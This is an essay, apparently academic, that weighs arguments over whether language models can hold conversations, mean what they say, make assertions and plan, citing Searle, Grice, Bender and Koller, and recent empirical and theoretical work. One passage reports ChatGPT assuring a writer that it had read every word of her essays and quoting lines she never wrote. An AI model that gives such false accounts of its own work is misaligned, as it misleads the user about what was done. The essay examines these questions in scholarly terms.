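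Perhaps the objection is that a chatbot has to answer, whereas a person can walk away. That is true of chatbots as companies usually deploy them, but a witness under oath also has to answer and still chooses her words. A program could also remove the obligation, without altering the model, by leaving it running and letting it choose when to write. Whether the machine would have a reason of its own to start talking is a question about its purposes, which the way it is prompted does not settle.

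The point about appropriateness is even weaker, because it rests on confusing the aim of the training with the nature of what it produces. Parents also train children to say what others find acceptable, and a shop assistant's remarks at work serve a goal, yet nobody concludes that the grown child or the assistant is not really using language. Carchidi adds that a base model needs this training before it will answer appropriately, but that objection applies only to base models.

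Strong unboundedness depends on whether a model's words express any thoughts, and the number of sentences the model can produce does not show whether they do.

Chomsky and the linguist Andrea Moro also argue that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. An impossible language breaks the pattern of human grammar, for instance by always putting the word for "not" third in a sentence. People can work out such a rule as a puzzle, but they don't absorb it as grammar. Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, on possible languages and on invented impossible ones. The models learned the possible languages more efficiently and mastered them better. Carchidi, who reports the result, accepts that "equal facility" may be an exaggeration, but replies that the models did still learn the impossible languages. That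 is a fair objection to treating a language model as a theory of how children learn to speak. It has little bearing on conversation, because the ability to learn impossible languages doesn't prevent a model from using English.

### A mathematical argument against machine dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, made a bolder claim that does not rest on free will: no computer could talk with a person about an open-ended range of topics without the person having to make special allowances for it. They argued that nobody can construct a mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so nobody can write a program that implements one. Their claim was about behaviour, and they set consciousness aside. They thought machines might still manage to book a haircut by telephone.

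They have not changed their position since. While the second edition of their book was in preparation, Smith (2024) wrote in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that nothing in their arguments had changed since before ChatGPT. Their case rests on three hurdles, which the 2019 paper calls insurmountable: no type of mathematical model fits dialogue, there can never be enough data to train one, and a machine cannot use what speakers say to learn what they leave implicit.

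### No type of model fits

On this account, dialogue is a process that unfolds over time and involves chance, and mathematicians have only a few ways to model such processes. Differential equations suit processes with few variables, such as heat spreading from a source, but a conversation has far too many. The usual models of share prices assume that each change is independent of the past and follows a bell-shaped distribution, and neither assumption is true of dialogue. Dialogue also lacks the Markov property, because the probability of its next step doesn't depend only on the present one. Landgrebe and Smith imagine that Mary says something in the seventh round of a conversation that Jack can understand only by going back to the third. It reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, so his reply makes sense to him but surprises her.

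They are right that conversation is not Markov in its last utterance, but it doesn't follow that no model fits. Take a conversation of three lines. Ann says either "I've packed the umbrella" or "I've packed the sunhat", each half the time. Ben says, "Sorry, what did you pack?" Ann repeats herself. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three lines, then:

P(x₃ = "The umbrella" | x₂) = 1/2

P(x₃ = "The umbrella" | x₁ = "I've packed the umbrella", x₂) = 1

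A model that takes in both earlier lines is right every time, whereas with only Ben's question it can do no better than a coin toss. Treating the whole conversation so far as the present state restores the Markov property.

Language models work in this second way. Each factor in the formula for the probability of a text conditions on all the tokens before it, and the formula holds for any sequence of tokens, without assuming independence or bell curves. In practice a model can take in only a limited length of text, so it will lose the start of a long enough conversation, but engineers have extended that length many times. Landgrebe and Smith grant the main point in the same paper, where they describe a machine's utterance as a prediction conditioned on the previous utterances and the context.

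Jack's private memory is harder, because it appears nowhere in the conversation and no model could predict his reply from the text. But Mary couldn't predict it either, and she can still talk to him. What she needs is a suitable answer to whatever he says. Landgrebe and Smith compare utterances to the decay of a radioactive atom, which nothing beforehand explains. The comparison doesn't help them. Physicists cannot say when a given atom will decay, but they know the probability, and they model decay very well. (A few pages later the paper mentions radioactive decay as something that differential equations can handle.)

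The argument in their book is broader. Simon (2023), who reviewed it, says it depends on the claim that AI systems cannot "adequately or synoptically" model complex dynamical systems. It may well be impossible to build a model that predicts everything Mary and Jack would say. But partial models can still be useful, and *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) gives the weather forecast as an example. Nobody has a complete model of the atmosphere, yet the forecast is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that conversation, unlike that decision, requires a complete model, even though people manage to talk without having complete models of one another.

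### Never enough data

The second hurdle is that human dialogue varies as much as human culture and behaviour, so nobody could collect enough of it to train a machine. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss recorded interviews as too stylised, and recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa as useless because they only show how people talk to machines. If a machine could handle only conversations already in its training data, collecting enough of them would indeed be impossible. Even if every remark allowed just 100 sensible replies, a series of twenty replies could go 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways, and no archive could hold more than a tiny fraction of them.

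No person has heard them all either, but people learn patterns that they can apply to new cases, such as "bad mopper". The argument depends on whether a network can do the same, and on this point Landgrebe and Smith relied on the machines of the day. GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in a test that included questions such as which US state is largest by land area. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, which its makers said had talked with more than 660 million users, fell back on replies like "I don't know" and grew less coherent as a conversation went on. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that anyone who talked to such a program would realise immediately that it was not human.

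They also predicted that datasets orders of magnitude larger than those behind Google Translate would not help. That prediction has held up poorly. Later models with the same basic design as GPT-2, but with far more data and further training, have passed controlled versions of the Turing test.

Their case against reinforcement learning has not held up either. They argued that it works only where a machine can score its own attempts automatically, as in Go, and that a conversation has no winner. Developers got around this by training a second network to predict which answers people prefer and using its predictions as the score. These automatic scores are imperfect, but training on them made chatbots much better at answering what people ask.

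Another doubt is whether machines can handle novelty. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) explains, Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that the systems behind intelligence are non-ergodic, meaning that averages don't capture them and new behaviour can emerge at every stage. A model trained last year, for example, was not trained on this year's slang. Landgrebe and Smith point out that language models go wrong where their training data are thin, and that they have invented journal articles and even valleys in Switzerland. These failures are real, but they vary in degree, and a conversation can supply some of what the training lacked. If two colleagues explain to a model that they call drizzle "a Tuesday", the new usage becomes part of the text on which its next reply depends. The anonymous reviewer thought that the book rested very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions",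 and the claim about novelty seems to be one such proposition.

### What speakers leave unsaid

Speakers leave much of what they mean implicit. Landgrebe and Smith mention a linguist who tried to spell out everything in the question "Go anywhere today?" and had not finished after 15 lines. In another of their examples, the salmon caught the smelt because it was quick, but the otter caught it because it was slow. They read "it" as the salmon both times, quick enough to catch a smelt but too slow to escape an otter, and a reader has to know something about which animals eat which to work this out. They admit in a footnote that the second "it" might be the smelt. Such interpretation happens inside the hearer, so no transcript records it, and they conclude that no collection of transcripts could teach a machine to interpret.

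But other texts often state what one conversation leaves unsaid. Many books on river wildlife, for example, mention that otters eat salmon, which the sentence about the otter leaves out. Transcripts also contain indirect evidence of how people interpreted a remark, because they include the next remark. If someone answers "Go anywhere today?" with "Only the dentist", she evidently took the question to be about her day. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people can observe one another's interpretations only indirectly, for example through what the other person says next. Language models now routinely resolve pronouns like those in the fish puzzle.

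People also read faces and silences. A pause at a remembrance dinner differs from a pause at a cocktail party, and either might mean that the conversation is over or that one person is waiting for the other to give in. A text-only model misses these cues, but so do friends who write letters, and engineers can add sound and pictures. Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly that responding well to a silence takes a lifetime of experience and wanting something from the exchange, such as to heal a rift. A machine may learn from books how people heal rifts, but that does not make it want to heal one. This part of the objection still stands, but it now concerns whether machines can have intentions rather than what they can learn from data.

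### The reply to language models

Landgrebe and Smith addressed language models in their reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who had argued that machines can understand language. They say that a model merely computes conditional probabilities over strings of symbols. The people who wrote its training texts meant something by them, but a written sentence loses its immediate connection with the writer's intentions and keeps only a trace of them in the way its words connect. On their account, the model captures this trace, which is syntax, and its output has meaning only when a human reader interprets it. They compare calling this understanding to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and claiming to fly.

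Whether or not this is right, it addresses a different question from the one they asked earlier. In the 2019 paper they said they were going a step further than John Searle, who argued that computers do not understand the symbols they handle. They denied that a computer could even behave as a human speaker does. Against Søgaard they rely instead on Searle's point that machines perform only syntactic operations. If a machine does converse as people do by computing conditional probabilities, their 2019 conclusion is false, even if the machine understands nothing it says.

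Two claims in Smith's 2024 paper are hard to reconcile. He writes that every conversation between human beings is a complex system for which nobody can obtain representative data, and that this is why callers who reach a chatbot start looking for a way to get through to a person. Yet he also lists language production and interpretation, alongside chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has already shown it can perform. He could reply that conversation takes more than producing and interpreting sentences, but he would then have to say what else it takes, and the most likely candidate is again intention.

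Landgrebe and Smith do not think that intention requires human biology. At the end of the main text of their 2019 paper, they allow that any entity could evolve to hold convincing conversations if it had real intentions and could change itself as our ancestors' genes changed over some three million years. They argue that no machine could do this, because engineers can build only what they can describe mathematically, and nobody can describe a will that way. But nobody wrote down the equations of conversation before building a language model. Engineers chose a design and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure found the weights. Landgrebe and Smith knew that such procedures can produce models that no human could construct by hand. Perhaps no such procedure will ever produce an intention, but our inability to write the equations for one is not a reason to think so.

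## The view that language models produce words without communicating

A person can accept that a machine may find suitable words for any conversation and still deny that it is talking to anyone. Emily Bender and three colleagues expressed this view in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that put words together by probability. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, quote their argument that people who read fluent text supply a meaning from their own command of the language, and that if the system meant nothing by the text, their sense of having understood someone is an illusion.

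No transcript could refute this view, because it concerns how a model comes to produce its words. Its defenders therefore have to say what models lack, and most say it is an intention.

### What it takes to mean something

The usual starting point is an analysis that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1957. Suppose Ann comes in from the street and shakes out her umbrella. Ben can infer that it is raining, but she hasn't told him. Suppose instead that she leaves the wet umbrella on his chair while he is out of the room, so that he will draw the conclusion himself. She intends him to believe that it is raining, but she still hasn't told him, because he would believe it just as firmly if he never suspected that anyone wanted him to. She does tell him if she catches his eye as he heads for the door and holds up the umbrella, because she then wants him to see that she is trying to get something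 across and relies on his seeing it.

Grice counted only the last case as a speaker meaning something. On his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends:

1. the utterance to have some effect on a hearer, such as a belief that it is raining;
2. the hearer to recognise that she intends this;
3. that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for forming the belief.

Grice's account explains what a speaker means on one occasion. Stone and Stojnić report that he hoped to explain the meaning of words and sentences in the same terms, and that later philosophers used speakers' intentions to determine even which word someone has uttered. A "racket" in the closet could be a noise or a tennis racket. These are two words with separate histories, and on David Kaplan's view the speaker's intention decides which one was uttered. If that is right, a machine without intentions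 produces no words at all, so its output isn't even an ambiguous remark.

Asserting and promising seem to require a commitment as well as an intention. If Ann tells Ben that it is raining, she vouches for it, and he can complain if it isn't. If she promises to meet him at the station with an umbrella, she is obliged to do so. A parrot that had learned to say "I'll bring you an umbrella" would have no such obligation.

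### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of rule books written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese, so a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running a program either.

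Searle's argument assumes perfect conversation from the start, so better chatbots don't weaken it. He concluded only that a machine can't understand just by running a program. He took brains to be machines, and allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain might understand too.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. So the man's ignorance leaves open whether the whole system, including the rules and the notes he makes while following them, understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. But a defender can say that the man now contains two sets of abilities that don't share information. He can't say in English what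 the Chinese conversation was about, even though he gives the right answer when asked in Chinese.

The systems reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance, though it doesn't show that the room understands anything. Without that inference, the argument rests on a strong intuition that a man with some books could not add up to a mind. There is reason to distrust it, since few people have reliable intuitions about a process as long as running a language model by hand. A network with 100 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second, the man would need more than 3,000 years to write a single token.

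### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) direct their argument at language models and make predictions about behaviour. They use "form" to mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn the relation, because its training data contain only one side of each pair.

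In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, since a coherent reply is usually enough. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies with what B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she gives it a meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller say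 it would fail a Turing test at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

The story is meant to show both that the octopus has not learned meaning and that its writing will eventually reveal this. Searle never made the second claim, and the evidence now counts against it. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots routinely give usable advice in reply to such questions. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people always have something new to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network can generalise instead of memorising, an objection that also applies to Landgrebe and Smith's argument about data. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, review evidence that networks trained only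 to predict words develop internal representations of grammatical structure and of relations between concepts.

Bender and Koller could defend only the claim about meaning. They do something like this when they discuss translation programs that learn from texts in two languages without matched translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If success wouldn't show understanding, however, then the octopus's failure with the bear doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

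A better answer for a defender of the octopus argument is that today's models have learned from more than text. They have learned from rewards in post-training, many have also learned from images, and agents have learned from the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings, and say that their argument doesn't apply to other systems. They accept that a system could learn meaning from pictures or records of successful communication, to the extent that these reveal what speakers intended. They even count the tests that programmers include with their code as "partial grounding", provided the system can identify and interpret them.

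If the octopus argument is sound, the limit applies to a design that most chatbots no longer follow. A sceptic might say that the additions to that design are superficial because a model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, and van Dijk and colleagues cite evidence that it does. But where that training used only text, this would mean that text alone had taught the model far more than the octopus could supposedly learn.

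### Words with a history

The octopus argument also assumes that a word refers to a thing because its user has learned to connect the two. Many philosophers have rejected this assumption for people since the 1970s, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) applies the same reasoning to machines.

They imagine a student called Luke who reads in a short article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. This is all he has ever heard about Peano, and it is false, because the proof was Gödel's. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. According to the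 Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories*, people borrow reference from those earlier in the chain and don't have to remember who they borrowed it from.

A language model might have learned "Peano" from the same article. The text it was trained on has a history too, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no way of knowing about it. They don't claim to have proved this. Their main point is that a lack of experience with Peano can't disqualify the model from referring to him, since Luke has none either.

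Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone cannot determine what it refers to. Every sample of water that anyone ever pointed to contained oxygen, so the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as much as to water. Something else must explain why the word refers only to water. Ostertag adds that Saul Kripke, who did most to establish the historical account, never thought a causal chain was enough. Kripke held that each person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from.

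The oxygen problem shows that somebody's intentions or habits had to single out water, but not that every later user's must do so again. Kripke's condition is harder to avoid. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that an intention of this kind may be necessary, but think it could be slight, like that of a child who uses names correctly and has never thought about what reference is. They leave open whether a language model has even that.

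Stone and Stojnić deny that an utterance needs a matching intention to have a meaning. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions, though he never intended to give her any. The example shows that what a message means can differ from what its sender had in mind. It is weaker evidence that a message can have a meaning when its sender had nothing in mind, because the doctor did intend to write an English sentence to someone.

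Their stronger argument is that critics of chatbots have to assume that the output means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading every word, praised the essays and quoted lines that she had never written. Anyone who objects that those statements were false is assuming that they meant something. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) tries to avoid this assumption by treating the output as literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe that users play with the chatbot. But Guinzburg wanted to know whether ChatGPT had read her essays, not whether it had broken the rules of a game.

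A chatbot may not be communicating even if all its sentences have their ordinary meanings. A pupil who copies out sentences about a gardener's aunt is writing meaningful sentences, but isn't telling anyone about her. Stone and Stojnić set aside the question of whether the chatbot itself means anything, and the history of a word cannot settle it.

### Aims that do the work of intentions

To communicate in Grice's sense, a machine would need an intention, or something with the same function. According to Stone and Stojnić, an intention commits an agent to an outcome and rules out options that don't fit with it. For example, a booking assistant might have to find out when a passenger wants to travel. It asks, and the passenger answers, "The weekend after my birthday." It asks when her birthday is, works out the date, checks it with her and stops asking. A single aim governs what the program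 writes over several exchanges and is adjusted to what the passenger has and hasn't made clear.

Van Dijk and colleagues, drawing on Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty, argue that we can't observe intentions in other people either, and attribute them because doing so lets us predict behaviour without knowing how brains work. On this view, it is reasonable to say the assistant intends to find out the date if that description predicts what it will do next. The weakness of the view is that people also find it useful to say a thermostat wants the room warmer, though hardly anyone takes that literally.

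Stone and Stojnić think it is hard to find real communicative intentions in a chatbot. Its training rewards whole texts for suiting the dialogue, and nothing guarantees that the chatbot will favor texts that convey one particular proposition. The rewards reflect the average preferences of paid raters, not what the current user believes. They also doubt that anything in such a system corresponds to Grice's further condition that the effect must come about through the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention. They add that reasoning traces and extra instructions constrain the output but do not remove these difficulties.

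These are good reasons not to assume that training produced communicative intentions, but they don't show that it failed to. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced creatures who intend to communicate. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what training has produced in it.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, examined whether models represent the user's intentions. Someone who shares a finished project may want it recognised or evaluated, and chatbots often criticise work that the sender only wanted to show them. Kwon applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activations, to six models from four families. The probe identified which response the sender wanted regardless of the wording, even in the base models. Yet three of the six models did not act on this information by default.

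So a model can represent what a person is trying to do with a message and still reply as if it didn't. This matters for Grice's analysis, in which hearers have to recognise speakers' intentions. It doesn't show that models have intentions of their own. That would require finding an internal representation of what the hearer is to believe, and showing that it controls what the model writes.

### Whether a chatbot can assert or promise

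Even a machine with aims might be unable to make assertions, if asserting means answering for what one says. On the other side, Freiman and Miller (2020) asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement through the same loudspeaker. Travellers learn the gate number in the same way from both. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) rejects their conclusion but concedes that it isn't enough to reply that the concept of assertion involves belief and intention. His opponents could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and maintain that it passes on knowledge in the same way.

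An airline takes responsibility for what its employees say and for what its loudspeakers announce, so perhaps it makes assertions through its machines. This account fits a recorded message better than a chatbot's reply, because nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or knew what they would be. If the chatbot offers a passenger a refund that the company's rules don't allow, the company may have to pay, but it is odd to say that the company promised her one. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that assigning the commitments to a proxy such as the company doesn't solve the problem, because people can't make sense of an exchange with a chatbot unless they attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. On this view, people may have to broaden their notion of responsibility.

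In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that an entity can make assertions only if its output has the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that base models fail the first condition, and that models trained further for correctness may meet it but still fail the second.

How serious that failure is depends on what counts as a sanction. A user who catches a chatbot in a falsehood usually can't damage its reputation with the next user, and the chatbot often keeps no record of the complaint. But engineers could build an agent that keeps its memories, trades under its own name and loses business when it misleads customers. This agent could be sanctioned if a sanction is a penalty that changes future conduct, but if a sanction has to hurt, the question is again whether machines can have feelings.

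Sparrow et al. (2025) set a higher standard in *The Testimony Gap*. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that asserting is an action for which the speaker is answerable, so only moral agents can give reasons or evaluate them in discussion. On this view, a machine that can't be held responsible for its actions can't be held to account for what it says.

Almotahari gives a different argument for a similar conclusion, that present-day language models can't make assertions. Asserting, he argues, requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that people do at their best, which in turn requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for each other, meaning that each is disposed to give proper weight to the other's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. In his view, present-day language models can't have this respect,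 because if they showed it to us, we would be freeloading unless we returned it, and we don't owe them any respect in return.

Almotahari's step from what we owe the machine to what it can do is doubtful. He defines discursive respect as a disposition, and whether a chatbot is disposed to take account of a user's goal depends on facts about the chatbot. Even if it is so disposed, we may owe it nothing, because freeloading is unfair only to someone who has interests of their own. He could answer that only a being with such interests can really deliberate, and so show real respect, but that would need its own argument. In any case, he limits his conclusion to present-day models.

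### Talking as something people do together

A fluent speaker can also fail to communicate in a more practical sense. In conversation, people keep track of what their partner already knows and build up a shared shorthand. *TRACE (2026)* describes a game that psychologists have used to study this for over forty years. Two players see the same abstract figures in different orders, and one describes a figure so that the other can find it. Over several rounds, the pair settles on a short name for each figure. These names are called conceptual pacts because they are temporary agreements between particular partners.

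In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 instances, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since surpassed. Each pair played a game using boards of 20 coloured shapes. An informant, who saw which shape was the target, described it to a guesser, who could ask questions before choosing. The pair earned a point and swapped roles after a correct choice, but lost two points and continued the round after a wrong one. The models received pictures of the boards and a record of everything their pair had said and seen.

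| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per correct choice, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per correct choice, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Average length of a turn, in tokens | about 7 | about 59 |
| Content words per round late in the session, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

People started with discussion and ended with labels such as "the batman", while GPT-5 kept writing descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

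Two players who describe the same shape will share some words even if they have never met. To control for this, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different real pairs that had described the same target at a similar stage of the game. Among people, the odds that a turn contained an expression shared with the other player were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both kinds of pair, so its wording overlapped with a stranger's as much as with its partner's.

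This is good evidence that the GPT-5 pairs formed little or no private shorthand, although the test had weaknesses. Overlap was already 98%, so real pairs had almost no room to score higher than artificial ones. A game between models ended as soon as an informant revealed the target's label, so a pair referred to each shape only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Nothing in the game rewarded brevity. Wang and colleagues reply that people were already shortening their descriptions at the second mention, under instructions that didn't ask for brevity either.

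Similar evidence comes from *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, Inan and colleagues, 2025), which used four measures of how partners build shared understanding. *TRACE* reports that leading models differed from people on at least three of these measures when they played against themselves.

None of this suggests a principled limit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models did form conventions once their training rewarded short messages as well as success. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data (2026)* describes a purpose-built program that keeps an explicit record of the names a pair has agreed on. In a test on more than 15,000 human utterances, the program needed 65% fewer utterances than people to settle on shared names, but it matched a single expression correctly only 41.66% of the time.

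The same experiment also counts against the octopus argument. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects. GPT-5 found the right shape from a verbal description in 95% of rounds, compared with the 5% expected from choosing at random among 20 shapes. Both players were copies of one model, so they may have shared habits of description that a human partner would find less helpful, but they did connect the words with the pictures.

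### What experiments could settle

Much of this dispute can be tested experimentally. Researchers could tell a model that Ben has already seen the rain, and check whether it stops warning him and starts talking about trains. If they found a pattern inside the network that seemed to represent Ben's beliefs, they could alter it and see whether the message changed to match. They could check whether an agent that says it will do something tomorrow does it and, if not, whether it admits the failure. Messages between agents would be especially informative when no user had asked for them.

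If a machine did well on all of these tests, anyone who defines communication as successful coordination between two parties would say that it communicates. A follower of Grice would ask whether the state that controls its messages is an intention, and might accept that it is if the state represents both the hearer's belief and the hearer's recognition. Sparrow and colleagues would still deny that the machine communicates unless it were a moral agent. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that artificial utterances satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people are inclined towards both answers.

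The choice between these accounts is not arbitrary, because it affects whom people may trust or blame. But no further experiment on conversation would settle it. If the right account requires moral agency, and no machine could be a moral agent, then there is a principled limit on what machines can do with language. A machine could still tell a commuter that it will rain at five, explain why, and correct itself when the forecast changed, but the commuter could not hold it to its word.

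## The view that predicting the next word rules out planning

The other half of the old claim is that machines cannot plan for the future. The computer scientists Cal Newport, Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati have defended a version of it for language models. They accept that other kinds of program can plan, but hold that a system that writes by predicting one token after another cannot, and each gives a different reason.

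### Whether a language model can look ahead

In March 2024 Newport summarised his New Yorker essay, which began with mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft researchers had given the model the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. Changing the first 4 to a 6 works, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. They also asked for a poem whose last line was its first line backwards. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the poem ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

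Newport argued that both tasks require simulating the future. People try out a change in their heads to see how it affects the total, and they think about the last line of such a poem while writing the first. He held that language models will never be able to do this, however large, because their "static and feedforward" architectures cannot repeat a step or explore new possibilities on demand. He expected progress to come from combining language models with planning programs.

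He was right about a single forward pass, in which information never returns to an earlier layer. But a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, and each pass reads what the earlier ones produced, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Newport's post. The poem took dozens of passes, but GPT-4 started it before working out an ending. A model that can write a reasoning trace first can try several lines, reverse each one, and begin the poem only when it has found a line that works both ways.

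LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related point on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, so it cannot devote more effort to a harder question. He added that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. This considerably weakens his argument, because a model that writes a longer trace for a harder problem spends more computation on it.

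### What transformers can compute

Theorists have worked out how much difference the loop makes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. Circuits in the class TC⁰ use gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but the number of layers stays fixed. Under realistic assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, a transformer that answers as soon as it has read its input can solve only problems that these circuits can solve.

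Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person can keep track by remembering where the ball is after each swap. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve the general problem of combining a series of rearrangements of five objects if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the list. In the cup example, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, such as "cup 3", and then only has to look up where the next swap moves it.

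Some planning problems are like this too. Deciding whether any route leads from one place to another through a network of one-way streets is about the simplest planning problem there is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer cannot solve it for networks of every size if it must answer at once, again assuming that some widely held conjectures are true. They prove that it can if it may write enough first:

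| Intermediate tokens, for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
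| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

"Polynomial time" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³.

In the proofs, the text that the transformer writes serves as a computer's memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes a token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction moved. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the earlier movements to get the machine's position on the tape, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step.

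These results show what a transformer could compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Several of the proofs also use a simplified form of attention, although Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof of the table's last line for the form used in real models. Real models can read only a limited length of text, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect running a large network for a polynomial number of passes to often be impractical. As for the limit on a single pass, nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a large enough network could handle any fixed number of swaps in one pass. Still, Newport claimed that no amount of size or training would make iteration possible, but a model that reads its own output already iterates.

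### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument is about length. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then acceptable with probability 1 − *e*. If the second has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened before, both are acceptable with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*). For *n* tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

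With *e* = 0.01, the chance of success is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this as a half-life. The chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%.

LeCun (2024) presented the formula in lecture slides, where he called language models "doomed" and said that only a major redesign could fix the problem. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, repeated these claims but added that the formula assumes independent errors. He had told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption".

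Even if the formula were right, a model could still complete a plan of any given length if its error rate were low enough. With an error rate of about 0.07% per step, it would complete 1,000 steps half the time. Success becomes impossible only if the text grows forever and the error rate stays above zero. Miranda also points out that the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one.

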